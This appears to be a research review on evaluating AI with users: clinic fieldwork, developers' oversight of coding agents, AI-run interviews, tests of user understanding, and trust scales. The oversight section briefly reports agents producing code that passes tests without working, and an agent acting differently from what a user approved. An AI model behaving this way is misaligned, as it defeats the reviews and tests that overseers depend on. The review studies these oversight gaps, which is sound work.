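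Labels can be wrong even when a remark seems clear. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 860 Microsoft developers, using language models to propose and apply labels that researchers reviewed. One developer, asked where they wanted AI to help with work such as documentation and mentoring, wrote "Everything", but answered "Communicating with coworkers" when asked where they did not want it. Anyone labelling the first answer alone would have recorded that the developer wanted AI to help with communication too.

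### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An early study of medical AI shows what researchers can learn by visiting the places where people use a system. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The clinics screened for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, by photographing the back of the eye. A nurse assessed each photograph, then sent it to an eye specialist. Google had developed a deep-learning system to read the photographs.

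Most nurses said they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability varied. They also found that the system required better photographs than clinics with limited resources could always produce. Rejecting a poor photograph may prevent a wrong diagnosis, but the nurse then has to find another way to get the patient diagnosed.

Accuracy figures give little sign of this problem. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reports that a deep-learning system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 of the patients, including people with eye disease, people with poor vision and people whose photographs could not be graded. Neither number shows why a photograph came out badly or how a failed one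 affected the nurse's work.

At the time, US and European approval standards focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve results for patients, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the fieldwork, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Beede and colleagues recommend doing this kind of fieldwork alongside accuracy trials, before a system is widely used. A developer who learns about problems with the photographs at that stage can still change the quality threshold, the camera or the instructions to nurses.

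### How developers oversee software agents

Unlike the nurses' system, which did one narrow task, software agents plan and carry out whole programming tasks, using tools and changing files, so their users have to supervise actions as well as answers. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they do this.

All 17 developers used agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found participants through professional contacts and referrals. Twelve also worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The video interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour. The researchers let the developers define oversight themselves, then asked what they did before, during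 and after an agent's work.

Dhanorkar first labelled passages, often in the developers' own words, such as "set deny lists". She then grouped these labels into 13 broader ones, which she and Passi condensed into two themes: the forms that oversight takes and the shortcuts developers use. They disagreed at first about whether setting limits for an agent and planning a task with it were one form of oversight or two. When they reread the interviews, they saw that developers set limits before giving the agent a task but steered it actively while planning, so they counted them as two forms.

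| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
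| Monitoring during the task | Glanced at the agent's log or its stated reasoning, but rarely | The reasoning could be confident and wrong, and it was hard to get an agent back on track |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, ran tests or had another model judge it | The code was unfamiliar, and each correction meant reviewing it again |

Earlier research had treated oversight mostly as watching a system and checking its output. These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, hoping to have less to repair later. This preparation may also explain why they seldom watched the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small, quick tasks made monitoring seem unnecessary.

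How much developers checked also depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The chance of a mistake reaching other people would differ between these cases even though the agent's benchmark score would be the same.

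Reading everything took too long, so the developers used four shortcuts when reviewing. They judged an agent's work by its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Each shortcut can fail in a predictable way. For example, an agent may depart from its plan, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on code that passes its tests but does not work properly.

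The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people use it when they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit". A company that recorded only whether someone had reviewed the code would have counted this as a thorough check.

The researchers acknowledge that the four forms of oversight partly reflect the questions they asked. People asked what they do before, during and after a task tend to give answers that fit those stages. However, the developers distinguished planning from monitoring without prompting. The study also relies on developers' own accounts of their reviewing, which nobody observed.

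For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They describe three main ways people there supervise agents: auditing finished work, monitoring in real time and steering. These overlap with the developers' habits, which suggests that those habits are not peculiar to programming. However, Passi worked on both studies and may have brought the same categories to each, so this is weaker evidence than two unconnected studies would provide.

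### What small studies can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Go developer's account shows that a person can read every line of an agent's code and still lack the knowledge to judge it. Interviews and transcripts can also show how a failure happens, which helps a designer choose a remedy. For example, showing this developer more of the code would not have helped.

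Small studies are quite good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that it comes up at least once in n interviews is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Interviewing 17 users gives researchers an 83% chance of hearing about a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 16% chance for one that affects one in a hundred. These figures assume that the researchers chose participants at random and that everyone affected mentions the problem, so the real chances are often lower. Even a careful study could easily miss a rare but dangerous failure.

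Such a study also cannot show how common a problem is. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced, frequent users, who could tell them more about emerging practices. They expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they did not interview any.

Interviews can also describe an experience vividly without showing what caused it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it, and they cite the developers' interviews among their evidence. The developers described feeling distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time trying to change a font size. But the researchers who interviewed them spoke to each developer only once and had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show that anyone's skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues have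 to rely on other research for that part of their argument.

### Interviews conducted by AI

Interview studies have traditionally been small because each interview takes hours of a researcher's time. Several groups now have a language model ask the questions. The largest projects use Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. It then conducts the interviews, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers, and helps the researchers find themes and quotations in the transcripts.

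Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool in 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, it invited Claude users to be interviewed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The largest earlier qualitative studies that the company could find had about 60,000 participants each.

In a sample this large, an experience shared by one participant in a hundred would turn up about 800 times. The follow-up questions also drew out answers that a fixed questionnaire might have missed. Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some talked about seeing more of their families. One office worker in Colombia had finished work early enough to cook with their mother.

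The sample was very large but may still be unrepresentative. The participants were active Claude users who accepted an invitation, so people who had tried AI and given up were unlikely to be included. The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers define a category. Anthropic classified 27% of people as mentioning unreliability when asked about their concerns, and 37% as saying at any point in the same interviews that it got in the way of good decisions. Neither figure is an estimate for AI users in general.

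Interviews conducted at this scale may lack depth. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had a customised version of ChatGPT interview 66 people in Brazil about their work, by voice. Over 90% rated the experience positively, but 29% said that the questions were too generic, 29% that the interviewer was not sensitive enough to their answers and 27% that it did not go deep enough. When asked to compare human and AI interviewers, 38% leaned towards a human, 20% leaned towards AI and the rest were in the middle. Anthropic's tool received similarly high satisfaction ratings (98% of the professionals gave it at least five out of seven), but these results suggest that such ratings are weak evidence that its interviews were thorough.

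Gheyi and colleagues received only AI-written summaries, not the full conversations, so they could not check whether a summary left out an important detail or changed its meaning. Anyone doing a thematic analysis of such summaries would be unable to go back to what people said, which is the step that corrected the first grouping of Chloe's and Dev's remarks.

Guven and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct comparison of AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI interviewer or to one of two people with some interview training. All the interviews used the same text chat and the same guide, which covered when students do and don't ask for help with their studies. The students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

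| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total text from the student (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length of each answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped at least one question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

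The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it asked more than twice as many questions. Human interviewers got longer and slightly more specific answers, but both differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a considerable human advantage in specificity, of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The researchers also point out that more text is not necessarily richer, since a short phrase can convey a lot.

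Both sides of the comparison were at a disadvantage. The AI interviewer ran on a small open model, far weaker than current commercial ones. On the first day it repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. The human interviewers were not experts, and they interviewed by typing, without the tone of voice and facial expressions that help build trust. The results are most relevant to large projects that would otherwise hire assistants and train them quickly. They do not show how a current model would compare with an experienced interviewer working in person.

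Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. They may have found it less awkward to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its many follow-ups. Feeling less social pressure could also make people more candid. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of voice-based AI interviewers, suggests them for sensitive topics such as money and sex, where people may give a human interviewer answers that make them look good. It also recommends them where follow-up questions are not crucial and emotion is not central to the study. Those conditions would exclude many interviews about how a system failed someone.

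Interviewing more people does not make it easier to identify causes. Anthropic found that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Using AI for support might create that fear, or people who are already lonely might be more prone to both. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, has the same problem. It found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude, but people who feel well may find it easier to use AI deliberately.

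Interviewing more people also doesn't correct for inaccurate accounts of what they do. In the 2025 interviews, 65% of professionals said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed actual Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The professionals may have described their habits too favourably. The logs also came from different people, some of the professionals used other AI products, and users may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, any of which could explain the gap. Researchers would need interviews and logs from the same people to choose between these explanations. Anthropic planned to compare the two for scientists in one of its grant programmes.

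## How can evaluators tell whether users understand an AI system?

Asking people whether they understand a system is the quickest way to find out, but they can misjudge their own understanding, as the developer who released a feature in Go may have done. Researchers have therefore devised tests with right and wrong answers, though a user can pass some of them without knowing anything about the system.

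### What there is to understand

Suppose the insurance company's assistant also recommends whether to pay each claim. A claims handler may understand its *output*, meaning what the recommendation says and how it would affect the customer. They may also understand *why* the assistant made that recommendation, for instance because the customer waited a month to report the accident. Or they may know *when the assistant fails*, such as on handwritten dates.

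A person can have any of these kinds of understanding without the others. A handler who has seen a dozen misread dates knows to check dates, but may not know what causes the errors. The engineer who built the assistant may know how it processes a file without ever having heard about the misread dates. The handler's knowledge is more useful for deciding which files to open.

If the assistant explains its recommendations, the handler also has to understand the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which people misread explanations. Some mistook an explanation of a single decision for a general rule, and others inferred more from highlighted parts of an input than the highlighting could support.

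Users' mental models affect how they use a system. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists described ChatGPT as a search engine. Someone who believes that may see no need to read a software library's documentation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp and colleagues in which experienced users treated nonsensical answers as errors and carried on, while novices saw the model as acting on its own and found it uncanny.

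Whether a user's mental model is right depends on the product. Many chatbots can now search the web, so the scientists' belief would be partly true of them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that people move between chat tools with different abilities and have to keep revising their beliefs. An evaluator therefore has to compare a user's beliefs with what that user's version of the product can do.

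People may also trust a system more when their mental model of it is simpler. Wang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services. Participants had a simpler picture of how this worked for ChatGPT than for Google's Gemini, and they trusted ChatGPT's connections more and had fewer concerns about them. Wang and colleagues attribute the trust to the simpler picture, but participants' existing opinions of Google may also have contributed.

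### Tests and ratings

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists six ways researchers can find out what users believe: interviews, thinking aloud, teaching the system to someone else, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. The table applies five kinds of test to the insurance company.

| Test | What the claims handler does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to a new input | Reads a new claim and says what the assistant will recommend | Someone who knows insurance can score well without knowing the assistant |
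| Predict the effect of a change | Sees a claim and its recommendation, then says what the assistant would recommend if the customer had reported the accident sooner | The result depends on which changes the researcher chooses |
| Spot errors | Says which recommendations are wrong | Knowledge of insurance may again be enough |
| Explain it back | Tells a colleague how the assistant reaches a recommendation | Articulate people may get too much credit, and scorers may disagree |
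| Draw or describe it | Sketches what happens to a file after someone uploads it | An accurate sketch may be no help in predicting failures |

According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding because people may recognise or guess an answer they could not have produced. Open questions avoid this but take longer to score.

Many studies use ratings to assess understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the wording of researchers' questions. Some studies asked people to agree or disagree that "Explanations are easily understandable". Another asked them to name the three factors that had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, a question that, unlike the rating, can be answered incorrectly.

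In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people reported better understanding and more trust when a language model added written explanations to charts of an AI system's decisions. The explanations may well have improved their understanding, but plausible, mistaken ones could have produced the same ratings.

### Why a score of 80% can mean nothing

Suppose the assistant gives yes-or-no recommendations on 20 test claims and is right on 16. Maria knows insurance well but has never used the assistant. She works out the right answer to each claim and predicts that the assistant will give it. Her predictions are correct for 16 of the 20 claims, even though she doesn't understand the assistant.

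Tom has noticed that the assistant misreads handwritten dates. He correctly predicts its answer on 14 of the claims it gets right and three of the four it gets wrong.

| | Claims the assistant gets right | Claims it gets wrong | Total | Total if half the claims were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Tom | 14 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 85% | 81% |

Maria and Tom have almost the same total on the original test, although only Tom knows anything about how the assistant behaves. They differ on the items the assistant got wrong. If the evaluators chose claims so that the assistant was wrong on half of them, and Maria and Tom kept their success rates on both the claims it got right and those it got wrong, her total would fall to 50% and his would be 81%.

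Four error items are too few, because someone guessing at random would get at least three right 31% of the time. With ten, a guesser would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time.

*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations, warns of a similar problem. If a model is usually right, an explanation that reveals correct answers could help predict the model's answers even if it contains no information about how the model works.

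Error items still cannot show whether an explanation helped. Tom learned about the dates by using the assistant, so he might do just as well without any explanations. Evaluators need a baseline, which is how well people predict the same items when they have seen examples of the system's answers but no explanations:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

If handlers score 72% with explanations and 70% without, the explanations have added little.

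### Three experiments from before chatbots

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both precautions. They had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two kinds of model. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. In the second test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The edit might change "a bittersweet film" to "a teary film". The model was right on half the items, so a student who always gave the true answer would do no better than chance.

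Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 responses. Only two kinds produced a clear gain. LIME, which lists the features that counted for and against a decision, raised students' accuracy by 11 points on the income data. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised it by about 10 points on edited inputs. These results came from twenty comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance alone. Students also saw every item twice, so practice may account for some of the gain. But the margins of error were wide enough that the other methods may also have helped.

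The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. Explanations that combined four methods were among the best rated but brought no clear gain in accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so ratings and accuracy may be weakly related or unrelated.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people who could predict a model's output also used the model better. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some people could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone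 saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two differences:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

Here m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the person's guess at that prediction and uₐ is their own estimate. If someone guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, the model predicts $900,000 and the person then estimates $950,000, the simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $50,000.

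People who could see inside the two-feature model were the most accurate at guessing what their model would predict. But when making their own estimates, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

Seeing how the model calculated its prices also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see these figures stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not. In the fourth experiment, this difference almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The figures had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

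*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with the decision it was supposed to stand in for. People looked at 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people made that judgement themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. An explanation showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

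| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 with similar meals, 3.40 with ingredients | 3.44 with similar meals, 3.68 with ingredients |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

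Neither the prediction test nor the ratings from people making the real decision indicated that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. In those ratings, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, and they thought they understood the AI equally well with either explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

One likely reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decision. In a smaller study that supports this, 11 people thought aloud while making the decision, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction test had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

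The prediction test also had the weakness that Maria's score illustrates. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting the true answer. They averaged 64%. A prediction test without this weakness might have been a better guide to people's decisions.

### Explanations and displayed reasoning from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

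The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation said that a programme gives free or reduced-price school lunches to eligible pupils, which a participant could apply directly to a follow-up question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled participants. One compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but not a good guide to the model's next answer.

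With explanations, people predicted 84% of the answers correctly when the follow-up question changed a word such as "all" or "some", but only 40% when it reversed an assumption. A researcher could therefore make people's understanding look good or poor by choosing one kind of question over the other.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which parts of a model's displayed reasoning affected what came next. In solutions to simple maths problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. Eighty people then tried to pick the cause from four options in 50 questions.

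Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Those who expected to do well did no better than others, and neither did those with a background in science or technology. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

An example from the study shows why these scores are hard to interpret. A problem stated that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model later wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence where the model had repeated the distance, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the repeated distance changed nothing, presumably because the model could still find it in the problem. The test shows that people cannot foresee the effect of deleting a sentence, but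 it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked the more practical question of whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They chose difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. This reduced the chance that knowledge of the subject would be mistaken for understanding of the AI, as it was with Maria. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's other figures.

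| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuaded people without informing them. That conclusion seems too harsh on the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Only the explanations that argued both for and against an answer clearly reduced the share of wrong answers accepted in this sample, though the groups were so small that chance could explain differences of several points. All five groups still scored fairly close to the 50% expected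 from guessing.

Participants' ratings were again a poor measure of what helped them. They rated the AI's reasoning and the summary of that reasoning as least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, but those who saw the full reasoning tied for best at judging whether the answer was right.

### Do people understand the work that agents do for them?

Users of agents have more to understand, because an agent may make dozens of changes and then report that it has finished. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73.9% of software practitioners said they reviewed the agent's changes themselves, and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning or logs. The study's interviews suggest that checking does not always give people an accurate idea of what an agent will do. One participant approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

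Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people knew about code after an agent had written it. They had 54 computer science students, who didn't know that a test would follow, build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited the code directly, highlighted each change and summarised what it had done. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

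The students then had to recognise parts of their own code, say what a piece of it was for and predict how the website would change if that piece were different. Agent users had built better games in less time but scored much lower on the questions overall. The study found no clear deficit in predicting the effect of a change, so a test made up only of prediction questions could have missed the problem.

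Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time understood more than those who let changes through automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user. There were only seven of these careful reviewers, and they knew more about web programming to begin with, so reviewing each file may not have caused their better understanding.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared three short programs for each of 35 participants, who included students and professional developers. Participants wrote one program themselves, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three and had the participants look for them.

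| | Written by the participant | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time per error | 37 seconds | 60 seconds | 109 seconds |

Working with the chatbot therefore gave people some understanding of the code, but less than writing it themselves did. Memory accounted for part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Remembering a line helps people notice that someone has changed it, but may help less when they add a new feature.

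### When people feel they understand

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people thought they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this form of overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood it but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases. The rise in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants fits this pattern.

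People seem to have judged their own understanding more accurately in the programming studies. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people who used an agent reported weaker understanding than those who used a chatbot, and students' ratings of their understanding correlated with their test scores. Most of the agent users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), GitHub's Copilot improved programmers' performance but not their comprehension of an existing code base, and 10 of the 15 participants said it had not helped them understand the code.

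Oertel and colleagues also found that people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time per error. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored their own code and the chatbot's code the same. The scale may have hidden differences, since 24 of the 33 had already given their own code the top score.

These programmers had just worked with the code they were rating, and had seen it run or fail. People rating an explanation of an AI system often haven't had that chance to find out what they don't know, but a short test can provide it. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, people rated their understanding before and after answering six factual questions. The study's analysis used only the later rating, but comparing the two would show whose confidence fell after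 the test.

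## How is trust measured, and when is it calibrated?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. A questionnaire can show how much people say they trust a system, but to judge whether that is the right amount, researchers have to compare people's beliefs with how often the system is correct.

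### The most widely used trust scale

A trust scale is a set of statements, or *items*, that people rate, for instance from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers then average the ratings. The scale used most often in studies of AI comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Seven of its twelve items are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

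Jian and colleagues built their trust scale from ordinary words, whereas earlier scales had come from researchers' theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether words such as "honesty" and "betray" had to do with trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. In a third study, participants rated how similar pairs of words from a smaller set were. The researchers grouped the similar words into twelve clusters and used those to write the scale's items.

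Jian and colleagues had students rate how strongly words related to trust and to distrust. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was about −0.95, and the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, which would mean that one score can measure both. But the students rated words rather than their own attitudes to a machine. A driver may trust a car to brake in time and still be suspicious of what it does with their location data.

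Jian and colleagues did not validate the finished scale, as *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined it in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* and found that it was skewed towards positive ratings. A score slightly above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the US. Each person watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

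The researchers then used *factor analysis*, which finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying *factor*. A single factor running from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly. Two factors fitted better, although one of the three main measures of fit still missed the researchers' cutoff. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70 across people, which is strong but well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

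The wording of the items may explain part of the split. All the distrust items are unfavourable, and a person who tends to agree with any statement will score high on both factors.

Despite its faults, scores on the scale do vary with how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine choosing a phone plan with the help of an AI assistant they had used before. Average trust was 5.03 out of 7 when the assistant's last suggestion had been good, and 3.38 when it had left them with poor reception for six months. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, because stopping people to answer twelve questions disrupts the work a study is meant to observe.

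### What Cronbach's alpha can show

Most reports on a new scale give its *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of internal consistency, or how strongly the items go together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i (how much people differ in their ratings of it) and σₜ² is the variance of people's total scores.

Suppose a scale has five items, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The item variances add up to 5. The totals vary more than that because people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. Each of the ten pairs adds twice 0.5, so the variance of the totals is 5 + 10 = 15:

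α = 5/4 × (1 − 5/15) = 0.83

Researchers often treat alpha values above 0.8 as good. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be 5 and alpha would be 0.

Alpha does not show whether the questions measure trust. Five questions about whether an assistant is pleasant to use would also have an alpha of 0.83 if their correlations were 0.5. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Ten items with the same correlations would reach 0.91, so a researcher can raise alpha by asking nearly the same question again in different words.

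A high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single thing. For example, a scale could have twelve items with equal variances, six about accuracy and six about friendliness. If the correlation is 0.6 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups, alpha is still 0.82. Using factor analysis, McGrath and colleagues found two factors in Jian and colleagues' scale, although they report an alpha of 0.94 for all twelve items.

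Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had people rate whether a search result was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The ratings were clearly consistent with one another (alpha was above 0.87 for every search), but they may be closer to judgements of a text's credibility than of trust. Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, and someone reading about gun control for a survey has little to lose if the answer is wrong.

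Researchers therefore also compare a new scale with existing ones. Scores should correlate strongly with other measures of trust and less with measures of different things. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, scores on the trust items correlated at 0.85 with another trust questionnaire and at 0.41 with positive emotions. This is better evidence than alpha, although scores from two questionnaires that share a fault will also correlate.

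### Three scales for generative AI

Jian and colleagues wrote their items long before people could converse with machines, and several groups have since developed scales for generative AI. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed the Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS) in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. The newest of the three appears in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* by Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026).

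Lai and colleagues followed the usual steps. They took 14 candidate items from earlier theories and scales, tried them out in a pilot survey of 127 people, and revised them after 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school. They then ran a larger survey in two waves. In the first wave (455 people), they looked for factors and dropped four items about benevolence and integrity that did not group as expected. They used the second wave (479 people) to check that the remaining ten items formed the same factors, since a pattern in one set of answers can be a coincidence.

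| Scale | People in the analysis | Items | Factors, with alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILLMI | 521 users of language models in the US | 6 | Closeness (0.89), reliance (0.78) |
| HAITS | 2,972 people in China and the US | 22 | Affective trust (0.94), perceived risk (0.89), competence trust (0.86), benevolence and integrity (0.81) |
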